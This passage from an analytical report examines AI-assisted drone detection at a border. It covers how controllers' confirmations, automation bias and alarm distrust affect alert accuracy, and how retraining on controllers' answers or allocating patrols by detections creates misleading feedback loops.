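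Software might be able to detect when a controller is overloaded. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, measured the pupil size and heart rate of 17 people in a surveillance simulator, where more than 11 waiting targets counted as high. The best method distinguished high from lower mental effort with 83 percent accuracy in people whose data it hadn't trained on. But it recognized only 55 percent of the periods of lower effort, so it would often report strain when there was little. An agency could use such a signal to pass alerts to a colleague, if one is available. Rauffet warns that organizations sometimes use such monitoring only to reduce the size of their teams, and a border agency with unfilled posts might be tempted to do the same.

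## What confirmation adds, and when controllers rely too much on the machine

If agents go out only after a controller has confirmed an alert, a real target has to get past both the software and the controller. The number of confirmed targets is therefore a product:

confirmed targets = real targets × recall × share of true alerts accepted

Mistakes follow the same pattern:

false confirmations = harmless tracks × false-positive rate × share of false alerts accepted

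In the weekly example of 10,000 tracks, the looser threshold gave 45 true alerts and 199 false ones. A controller who accepts 95 percent of the true alerts and 30 percent of the false ones makes 43 true and 60 false confirmations, so 42 percent of the confirmations are right. If the controller instead accepts 60 percent of the false alerts, there are 119 false confirmations, and the share that are right drops to 26 percent.

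| Controller | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | True confirmations | False confirmations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Careless | 95% | 60% | 43 | 119 | 26% |
| Careful | 95% | 30% | 43 | 60 | 42% |
| Like the sonar searchers | 80% | 25% | 36 | 50 | 42% |

These rates are plausible because the careful controller rejects false alerts almost as well as the trained sonar searchers did, and the careless one is about as easily misled as the people who had 2.5 seconds to judge each object.

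A confirmation multiplies the odds that an alert is real by the share of true alerts the controller accepts, divided by the share of false alerts the controller accepts. This factor is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, for the careful controller and about 1.6 for the careless one. The software's alert had already multiplied the odds by 45, though the comparison is a little unfair to the controller, who sees only the cases that were hard for the software to rule out. For nine in ten confirmations to be right, the controller could accept only about 2 percent of the false alerts.

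Even so, confirmation is very useful in enforcement. Without a controller, agents would respond to all 244 alerts. The careful controller cuts this to about 100 and spares 139 harmless people or animals a visit, but also rejects 2 real targets. Ignoring the controller's time, this is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 60 times as bad as a false alert.

A rescue team may consider a miss a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, in which case it should investigate any alert with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being real. About 1.6 percent of the alerts that the careful controller rejects are real, which is well above that threshold. Rejecting these alerts protects farm workers from a patrol, but it could also leave someone to die in the desert.

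Confirmation can't recover the 5 targets that never raised an alert. The combined recall of the software and the careful controller is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, and even a perfect controller would only raise it to 90 percent. At night it could be far worse. The detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested found nobody in simulated dim dusk, which would make the combined recall zero however careful the controller was. They point out that an operator who gets no detections on a night flight can't tell whether the area is empty or the system is failing to detect people.

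### When the same image fools both

A controller can be very good at telling people from rocks and still accept many false alerts. Suppose a controller would mistake 2 percent of randomly chosen harmless tracks for real targets, the same error rate as the software's. If the two made their mistakes independently, the controller would accept about 4 of the 199 false alerts, and about 91 percent of the confirmations would be right.

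But 2 percent of all 9,950 harmless tracks is also 199. If the software and the controller misjudge the same 199 tracks, the controller accepts every false alert, and precision stays at about 18 percent. The careful controller in the table is between these extremes, with 60 tracks that both misjudge. An agency that tests its controllers on ordinary footage could conclude that they are nearly perfect. It has to test them on false alerts from its own software to find out how they will do at work.

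The controller's errors are likely to overlap with the detector's. When a deer covers only 5 by 3 pixels in a thermal image, the controller has no more detail to work with than the detector does. The controller can do better only with other information, such as how the animal moves, how it looks from another angle or where the rancher keeps his cattle.

A detector may also help people more with finding objects than with judging them. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, a 2019 experiment, had people look for armed individuals in images, with and without a detector's help. It distinguished search errors, in which someone never looked directly at the target, from recognition errors, in which they looked at an armed person and took them for a harmless one. The detector did not reduce recognition errors among the better observers. Recognition errors fell among the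 weaker observers, but the reduction was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). A controller who receives an alert doesn't have to search, so the remaining task is mostly recognition.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a controller to make commission errors, such as confirming a cow as a person because the software drew a box around it, and omission errors, such as overlooking a person in the video because no alert came.

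Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

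A wrong confirmation doesn't prove automation bias, because the controller might have made the same mistake without the software. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use the more careful term "apparent over-reliance". To show that advice caused a mistake, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice, or what similar people decide without it.

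Omission errors are harder to study. At the border, only a controller who has the live video as well as the alerts could catch targets the software missed, and even that controller may stop looking for them. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), visual tasks can tire people so much that they look only at what the AI has highlighted.

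The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. An agency therefore has no general rate of false acceptance to put into the formula, but the experiments can suggest which conditions raise or lower that rate.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

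Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point on a task that resembles answering alerts. The cadets checked the wings and tail of ten aircraft against a guide to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds, and each aircraft was partly obscured. After their first answer, they usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

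The main results come from the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could work out the right answer from the visible features. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). The researchers also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the trials and the public in 45.1 percent.

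The first pair of figures understates the bias, because the 516 and 1,592 trials include those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. In a separate analysis, Kahn and colleagues used only the 870 trials across both groups in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for sex, age, practice scores and participants' knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They estimate that the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

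Even these estimates seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the real trials were about as accurate, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon roughly 11 percent of their right answers and the public roughly 35 percent. These figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

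The figures for rejecting correct advice probably have the opposite problem. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about as large as the number of all easier trials with AI advice, so the 44 and 45 percent seem to include every trial in which correct advice changed nothing. A cadet who said "enemy", heard the AI say "enemy" and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, which the data don't really support.

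The difference between cadets and civilians is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter much because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That may be true of the task, but many people got to know chatbots and their mistakes in those years. Because all the cadets answered in the later year, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the year from that of military training. The cadets were also volunteers from a single academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

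Encouragingly, the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. A border agency could give its controllers better information than these descriptions, such as how many of last month's alerts turned out to be real.

Border controllers may still do worse than the cadets, who had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. A controller normally sees the box before making a judgment, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI if they see its recommendation before forming their own opinion.

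The experiment also didn't test omission errors. In the trials without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they had no AI they could trust to alert them. The results don't show whether a cadet would notice an aircraft that the AI had failed to report.

### When rejecting takes more work

Confirming an alert often takes one click, while rejecting it may mean choosing a reason or drawing a better box. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. About half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one.

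The extra work led these workers to reject fewer figures. They let more wrong ones through, as the researchers had expected, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

At the border, the same tendency would probably do more harm because false alerts are common. Four of the seven figures that counted toward the test results were wrong, while more than four in five alerts are wrong in the weekly example. If having to give a reason for each rejection led a controller to accept an extra 5 percent of all alerts, the controller would make about 2 more true confirmations and 10 more false ones. The false confirmations would do further harm if the software were later trained on them.

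Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex. About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about AI and automation a week or more earlier. The sceptics caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may overlook errors when they evaluate it. Border agencies could have the same problem if they choose their most enthusiastic staff to test a new system.

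Half the workers could win a bonus of 75 pence by being among the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. The workers may also have been doing their best already, in which case paying controllers for accuracy or telling them to be more careful would achieve little.

It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This is surprising, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's first experiences with a system strongly influenced how they used it later. Ten tables may be too few for this effect to appear, whereas a controller has weeks to get used to a system.

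The workers caught 82 percent of the figures with a typing mistake and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent when they needed to understand the accounting rules to see the mistake. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds).

By analogy, a controller may easily reject a cow labeled "person" but find it much harder to reject a rancher labeled "suspicious". The first mistake is visible in a clear image, but to notice the second, the controller has to know who works in the area and when.

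No group in the experiment did the task without AI figures, so the experiment can show what made people accept more or fewer mistakes, but not how many mistakes they would have made alone.

### Experts doing their own work

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that studies disagree about automation bias largely because some participants, such as online workers paid a couple of pounds to read emissions tables, have little reason to care about the outcome. In their survey, nine studies found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another two gave experts work unlike their own. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, studies found much weaker bias or none.

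This is the best argument that a trained border controller would do better than the experiments suggest, but it rests on comparing studies that also differed in other ways. Several of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is in an image. To settle the matter, someone would have to give experts and crowd workers the same task.

Even experts follow some wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. More than half of the participants had over 15 years of experience. They made the estimates first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds.

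Without time pressure, the AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But when the question was whether the share was above or below 25 percent, a limit that matters for genetic testing, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer, while correct AI advice fixed 29 wrong answers.

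The 7 percent is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Kahn and colleagues' first figures have the same weakness. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI. A third round without it would have shown how often that happens.

Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more frequent. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it, but the mean error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues also found that people moved less toward the AI's estimate if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. People who felt more confident while using the AI moved further toward its estimate. A controller's confidence in a confirmation may therefore partly reflect the software's output.

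Pathologists work with tissue every day, often for decades. Border agents' familiarity with answering drone alerts depends on their experience. An agent who has tracked people on foot through the same valley for ten years may immediately recognize a dot on the screen as a cow heading for water, while a new recruit in an office two hundred miles away may never have seen the valley.

Expertise can also fade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a clinical study in which doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumors without it. Controllers could likewise lose some of the skill that makes their confirmations valuable, and their agency would not notice unless it tested them without the software.

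### Distrust after many false alarms

A controller who sees four false alerts for every real one may come to trust the software too little. Much of the early evidence on this comes from drone simulations at the University of Illinois in the 2000s. These simulations measured how people respond to alarms when they have other work to do, which newer studies of AI advice often leave out.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for faults in the aircraft. One group had an alarm that reported every fault. Two groups had alarms that were 60 percent reliable, one erring mostly by false alarms and the other mostly by misses. A fourth group had no alarm. The researchers told the pilots which kind of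 error to expect.

When the pilots were not busy, every group found all the faults. When a fault occurred while they were inspecting a target, the differences were large:

| Alarm | Faults found when busy | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 5 seconds |
| None | 92% | 11 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 15 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23 seconds |

Pilots whose alarm tended to miss faults or give false alarms did worse than pilots with no alarm. Eye tracking helps explain the result for false alarms. Pilots whose alarm was perfect or tended to miss faults looked at the gauges about 4 seconds after it sounded. Those who expected false alarms took 16 seconds, then spent more time checking whether the fault was real.

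The alarms concerned the drone's own gauges, so the percentages don't apply to alerts about people on the ground. Each group also had only about ten pilots. But the false-alarm problem was mild by border standards. That alarm gave three false alarms in the whole experiment, so at most about a third of its alarms were false, compared with 82 percent of the alerts in the weekly example.

Dixon and Wickens (2006) describe two simulations, with 32 and 24 participants, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. They ran both before the eye-tracking study. They distinguish compliance, responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds. False alarms were associated with slower or poorer responses to faults, and misses with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks, presumably because the pilots kept checking the gauges themselves.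 Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

Later experiments found that false alarms often reduced reliance as well as compliance, and that misses sometimes reduced both too. The eye tracking of Wickens and colleagues had already suggested that false alarms reduce reliance. Although the false-alarm-prone system announced nearly every fault, pilots using it spent 11 percent of their time looking at the gauges, twice as much as pilots with the perfect system. A border controller who distrusts the software might similarly spend more time on the live video and find someone it missed, but would then have less time for the alerts.

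Some distrust of alerts is reasonable. In the weekly example, 18 percent of alerts are correct, while only 5 of the 9,756 tracks without an alert are real targets. A controller who knew these figures would doubt each alert and assume that a track without one was not a target. That is sensible for any single track, but it means nobody would look for the 5 people the software missed.

Distrust can even look like an improvement to a supervisor who checks only precision. Suppose that after months of false alerts, the careful controller starts rejecting most alerts at a glance, and now accepts 60 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The controller then confirms 27 true alerts and 20 false ones a week, so precision rises from 42 to 57 percent. But the controller also rejects 18 real targets a week instead of 2. Together with the 5 that never raised an alert, 23 of the 50 targets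 get no response.

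## What happens when the system learns from the controller's answers

A wrong answer to one alert usually affects one patrol or one person. If the agency also uses the controller's answers to change the system, the same mistake can affect thousands of later tracks. Answers can change the system in four main ways, and an agency may use several at once.

| What changes | What the log records | What the agency updates | How a mistake returns |
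|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The share of alerts that the controller confirms | The score above which a track becomes an alert | Wrong confirmations make the alerts look accurate, so the threshold stays low and more false alerts follow |
| Detector | Each image, with the controller's answer as its label | The network's numerical settings | A cow that the controller took for a person becomes a training example of a person |
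| The drone's freedom to act | How often the controller agreed with the drone | The list of actions that need no approval | Careless agreement earns the drone more freedom, and the controller then checks less of what it does |
| Patrol routes | Where and when the controller confirmed a detection | The flight schedule | Extra flights find more people, which seems to justify more flights |

The promise that Greece's REACTION platform will "continuously improve" could refer to any of these, or to none.

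Agrawal and colleagues include both retraining and growing permissions in their design for river-rescue drones. If a drone classifies objects accurately, the operator may come to trust it and let it track victims without asking first. The operator can also change the score above which the drone starts tracking by itself. The drones share answers about sightings, so a wrong confirmation could mislead all of them at once. Agrawal and colleagues had not yet built and tested these interactions, so their design doesn't show how well such a system would work.

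River rescue also has the advantage that a boat crew soon finds out whether the drone saw a person or a log. In border surveillance, nobody visits the site of a rejected alert, and the people who triggered a confirmed alert may have left before agents arrive.

### Only alerts get an answer

In the weekly example of 10,000 tracks, the looser threshold produces 244 alerts, and the controller answers only these. The other 9,756 tracks include 5 real targets, but nothing in the log distinguishes them from cattle. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which cases get a label.

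The agency can leave the unanswered tracks out of the training data or treat them as harmless. If it leaves them out, the detector gets more examples of the people it already finds and none of the people it misses. If it treats them as harmless, only 0.05 percent of these labels are wrong, but those errors include a tenth of all real targets. These targets are probably the hardest cases, such as people lying still under branches.

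Recommender systems, which choose the films or songs a website shows, have the same problem because users can react only to what they see. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) explain that training on these reactions distorts the model, and testing on them distorts the evaluation. They cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies did not consider model updates when testing. A correction for bias that works in such a test can fail after several rounds of retraining.

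An agency could pay people to search all the footage for missed targets, but they would miss some too. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used image datasets. The new labels covered 5 to 60 percent more objects than the old ones, mainly because the original annotators left out small, crowded or partly hidden objects. Even after several people had searched each image, experts found that 4 to 12 percent of the objects were still unlabeled.

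### Labels that lean toward the suggestion

Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who correct a machine's suggestions tend to leave systematic mistakes, while people who label without suggestions make more random ones. Random mistakes, such as occasionally pressing the wrong button, partly cancel out in retraining because they give the network no pattern to learn. But if controllers confirm the same kind of warm rock as a target every evening, the network can learn to repeat that mistake.

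The clearest measurement of this pull comes from a text-labeling study, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations and marked which themes from a list applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. These majorities chose 40 percent of the language model GPT-4's labels when workers saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent in the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions.

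The suggestions also made people agree more with one another. The five annotators unanimously chose 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, but 38 percent when the suggested labels were highlighted in advance. An agency that has two controllers answer the same alert could therefore take their agreement as a sign of accuracy when it came from seeing the same suggestion. The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

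This task was subjective, and the annotators had no special expertise. The effect is probably smaller for a clear picture of a person. But a threat label is more like "mistrust of vaccines" than "person", because it also requires interpretation.

When people label images, a proposed label influences them more in some cases than in others. Penquitt and colleagues compared labels that people gave with and without a proposed class, which came from other annotators rather than a machine. People leaned toward the proposal for kitchen objects and in one general set of photographs, but hardly or not at all in a set of street scenes. The researchers conclude that the bias depends on how ambiguous the objects look, which is a concern for thermal images in which a deer and a person are both bright spots.

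Some reviewers change many of the system's suggestions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators labeling ambiguous videos accepted only 24 percent of the suggested segments unchanged and switched the label between normal and abnormal in 32 percent of cases. The 24 percent figure may overstate their independence, because moving a segment's start slightly also counts as a change. The 32 percent figure is more reassuring, since a controller who reversed a third of all threat labels would clearly not be approving them automatically.

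### Grading the software with its own alerts

The agency may also use the controller's answers to measure how good the software is. If the controller accepts 95 percent of the true alerts and 60 percent of the false ones, the log contains 43 + 119 = 162 confirmations out of 244 alerts. The agency would calculate a precision of 66 percent, while the true figure is 18 percent. In general:

measured precision = P × a + (1 − P) × b

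Here P is the true precision, a the share of true alerts that the controller accepts, and b the share of false alerts that the controller accepts. Different controllers can thus make the same software look excellent or poor:

| Controller | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Confirmations | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 45 | 18% |
| Careful | 95% | 30% | 103 | 42% |
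| Careless | 95% | 60% | 162 | 66% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 244 | 100% |
| Distrustful | 60% | 10% | 47 | 19% |

The distrustful controller's log is nearly right only because the rejected real targets and the accepted false ones almost cancel out. Among the first four controllers, the software looks better when the controller catches fewer of its mistakes. An agency that calculated recall from the same logs would always get 100 percent, because the logs don't include targets the software missed.

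Measured precision also changes less than true precision. It moves by a − b points for each point of true precision, and a − b is 0.35 for the careless controller. An update that raised true precision by 20 points would raise measured precision by only 7.

If the agency has tested its controllers and knows a and b, it can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true precision as (measured precision − b) / (a − b). But small errors in b change the estimate a lot. With the careless controller, an agency that put b at 55 percent instead of 60 would estimate a precision of 28 percent instead of 18.

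Schroeder and colleagues measured a similar inflation. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.47 when compared with labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The same labels scored 0.79 when compared with those from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the equivalent comparison. The two models often disagreed, so they can't both have been that close to the truth. Each group of reviewers had moved toward the model whose suggestions it saw. In the same way, two vendors could each show a border agency a log from its own trial in which controllers mostly agreed with its system, even if the two systems often disagreed.

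### What retraining does to the detector

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) used about 31,000 intensive care records to simulate yearly retraining of a model that predicted which patients would die within 48 hours. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm led to a recorded death, for example because doctors stopped treating a patient they wrongly believed to be dying. The model became worse at predicting the real outcomes, but its performance could appear stable or even improve when measured against the recorded ones.

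With a false-positive rate of 20 percent, complex networks deteriorated much faster than the simplest model because they could memorize the wrong labels. At 10 percent, the difference was unclear. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the researchers kept all the old training data, but considerable harm if they discarded it.

Adam and colleagues also simulated users who caught some of the mistakes. When users caught a random half of a model's false alarms, the model deteriorated less than one with a stricter threshold that produced half as many false alarms. This is encouraging for human review, but controllers don't catch mistakes at random. They tend to accept the false alerts that look most like people, so retraining would reinforce the most misleading cases.

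Finding the wrong labels afterward is difficult. Adam and colleagues tried three methods on credit records, and none identified the wrong labels better than chance. An earlier paper by the same team, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, found that AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, can hide the feedback loop, and that the false-positive rate reveals it more reliably. But a border agency can't calculate that rate from a log of confirmations, because it would need to know which confirmations were wrong.

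The agency could instead label each detection by what agents found on the ground, but that has a different bias. Suppose a drone correctly detects three people, who hear it and turn back before agents arrive. The agents find nobody, and the log shows a false alarm. Retraining then teaches the detector to ignore people like those three.

Hospitals have this problem when a correct warning saves a patient, because the warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. HealthDay (2023) describes a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted deaths (the share of harmless cases it correctly ignores) fell by 9 to 39 percent. The effect can also be small. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 consecutive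 alerts from a system used in a Toronto hospital and estimated that each retraining would reduce the system's AUC by less than 2 percent. However, these losses add up over time.

Training on machine-suggested labels can work better than this if people check the labels. In *Accurate weed detection in UAV grassland images via intelligent annotation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), software suggested labels for weeds in drone images taken at 30 to 60 meters, and people checked the uncertain ones. On 200 reference images, 92 percent of the resulting labels were correct, and labeling time fell from 97 to 32 seconds per image.

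*Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* (Karthik, Bédard and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated updates to a model that outlines the spinal cord in medical scans. Older models drew many of the training outlines, and experts inspected them and corrected the outlines on about 9 percent of the scans by hand. On scans of the same 49 people, the new version's measurements differed little from the previous version's. An automatic program repeats this comparison for each new release.

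Both results are encouraging, but the reviewers could study still images, whereas a border controller may have a few seconds and a blurry track. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for retraining on labels that eye doctors have reviewed. It mentions that doctors may accept confident but wrong suggestions, but leaves the rate at which they do so to future research. Without that rate, which is b in the formula, nobody can tell how far such a system's labels have drifted.

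### Learning to stay silent

The opposite drift starts when the distrustful controller, worn down by months of false alerts, rejects 18 of the 45 true alerts a week. If the agency retrains the detector on these answers, 40 percent of the real targets that raised an alert will be labeled harmless in the training data.

A self-adjusting threshold can have the same effect. Suppose the software raises its threshold whenever the controller confirms fewer than half of the alerts. The distrustful controller confirms 19 percent, so the software moves to the stricter threshold, which produces 35 true alerts and 20 false ones. If the controller's habits don't change, they confirm 21 of the true alerts and 2 of the false ones, or 42 percent of the total. The true precision is 64 percent, already better than the goal, but because the controller still confirms fewer than half of the alerts, the software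 raises the threshold again, and the system finds fewer people with each increase.

Adam and colleagues write that missed cases can corrupt the labels in the same way as false alarms. That holds in their simulation, where every patient's record contains an outcome, but misses are worse at a border. If the software repeats a false alert, the controller gets another chance to reject it, but when the software has learned to ignore a person, it sends no alert, so the controller gives no answer that could correct the mistake.

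Seasonal changes add to the danger. In a quiet week with only 5 real targets, nearly all rejections are correct, even if the controller rejects alerts without looking at them. A system that learned from those answers could enter the next busy season with a threshold that is far too high. The agency might welcome the drop in alerts. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer* warns that when a system's outputs alter the data it later receives, changes like these can look like improvement.

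### Learning one controller's habits

If the same few people answer most of a station's alerts, the software may learn to predict their answers instead of what is on the ground. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested software that retrained separately on each annotator's answers. After only 40 more answers, each annotator's version differed from the original in at least ten predictions. The annotators corrected many suggestions, but according to the paper, those who accept wrong ones may reinforce the model's mistakes.

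A border controller might dismiss every group with backpacks as hikers. After enough rejections, the software would stop flagging such groups, and the controller would confirm a larger share of the remaining alerts. A colleague on the next shift who would have looked more closely at these groups would not be alerted to them. Combining answers from several controllers reduces the influence of any one person, but it doesn't remove the effect of habits they share, such as confirming whatever moves along a well-known smuggling route.

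Personal habits can also reflect valuable knowledge. An agent who knows where a rancher's cattle drink could teach the software to ignore them. In the log, this looks the same as a bad habit, a long series of rejections in the same place.

### Freedom earned on a misleading record

Agrawal and colleagues propose to give a drone more freedom as it proves accurate. Judging its accuracy requires comparing its detections with something else, often the controller's own answers. Suppose an agency lets drones follow people without approval once controllers confirm 60 percent of the alerts. The careless controller's drones would qualify with 66 percent, while the careful controller's would fail with 42 percent. Both controllers' drones run the same software, so the rule would give more freedom to the drones that had been checked less carefully.

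The promotion is also hard to reverse. Once the drone follows people without waiting for approval, the controller has less reason to give an answer. The operator can still withdraw the permission, but that protects only against problems the operator can foresee, such as bad weather, and not against one that does not show in the log.

### Where the drones fly next

Police forces have already used software to choose where to patrol. The best-known program, PredPol, uses a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. But *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that seismographs record earthquakes everywhere, while the police discover many crimes only where they patrol. Drones likewise observe only the places they patrol.

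*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) describes the process with an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two neighborhoods. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, and an officer goes to the neighborhood of that color. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovered a crime, another ball of the same color goes in too, which makes a return to that neighborhood more likely.

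If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the urn's mix of colors eventually settles at a split that depends on chance and the starting mix. An urn that starts with one ball of each color is equally likely to settle at any split. If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10 and 11 percent, the neighborhood with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols.

In a simple border example that ignores random variation, two sectors each have 100 crossings a week. Drones cover the first sector 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, and detect everyone who crosses while they are there. The log shows 60 detections in the first sector and 40 in the second.

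If the agency divides its flights in proportion to these detections, the split stays at 60 to 40 forever, and the first sector looks busier in every week's log. If the agency instead moves another 10 percentage points of coverage each week to the sector with more detections, the first sector has all the flights after four weeks. The log then shows none of the 100 crossings that still happen in the second sector each week.

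The second rule can even favor the sector with fewer crossings. With 120 crossings in the second sector, the drones detect 60 people in the first and 48 in the second, so the flights still go to the first. The proportional rule does better initially because it gradually moves flights to the busier sector, but it keeps moving them past a fair share. After 20 weeks, the second sector would have about 96 percent of the flights but 55 percent of the crossings.

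Dividing detections by coverage corrects the count in this example. With equal crossings, 60/0.6 and 40/0.4 both give 100. This stops working when coverage falls to zero, because no calculation can recover the number of crossings in a sector that nobody watches.

Reports from outside the patrol system, such as a rancher's phone call or a ground sensor's signal, help because they don't depend on where the drones fly. In the urn model, they weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. They also have gaps, since some stretches of desert have no residents to call in a report.

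The strength of the feedback loop depends on the place and the method. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot-spot policing, an older practice that sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes. Both developed feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. In some cases it sent too many officers to White neighborhoods, the reverse of what an earlier study of Oakland had found. A border agency that plans its flights from old maps of arrests may therefore already have a feedback loop, even without AI.

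Semsar and colleagues also describe a field trial that found no significant racial differences in arrests between days planned by software and days planned by analysts. The trial is the most favorable evidence for such software, but it didn't test whether patrols became concentrated in certain areas over a long period.

### When people change their routes

People who cross a border respond to patrols. In southern Arizona, they have taken more dangerous routes to avoid surveillance. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt similarly argues that concentrating police resources on some areas can reduce crime there and increase it where the police watch less.

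Movement between sectors can weaken the feedback loop as long as drones still cover both. If 20 people a week switch from the first sector to the second, the first has 80 crossings and the second has 120. With 60 percent coverage in the first and 40 percent in the second, the drones detect 48 people in each, and the proportional rule then splits coverage evenly.

But if all the drones are in the first sector, the log becomes more misleading when people change routes. Suppose 80 of the 100 people who would have crossed there each week now use the other sector. Detections in the first sector fall from 100 to 20 a week, and the agency may conclude that its drones have deterred four in five crossings, even though the total across both sectors is still 200. If the second route is hotter or further from water, more people may also die on it, in places where no drones fly.

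### What the system gains by learning

A system that never learns keeps making mistakes that a local agent could correct in a day. Venkat and Anjali found that a threshold that suits one location can produce far too many false detections at another, and that a single rock can cause hundreds of them. An agency would save its controllers a lot of time by adjusting the threshold for each valley and teaching the software to recognize that rock.

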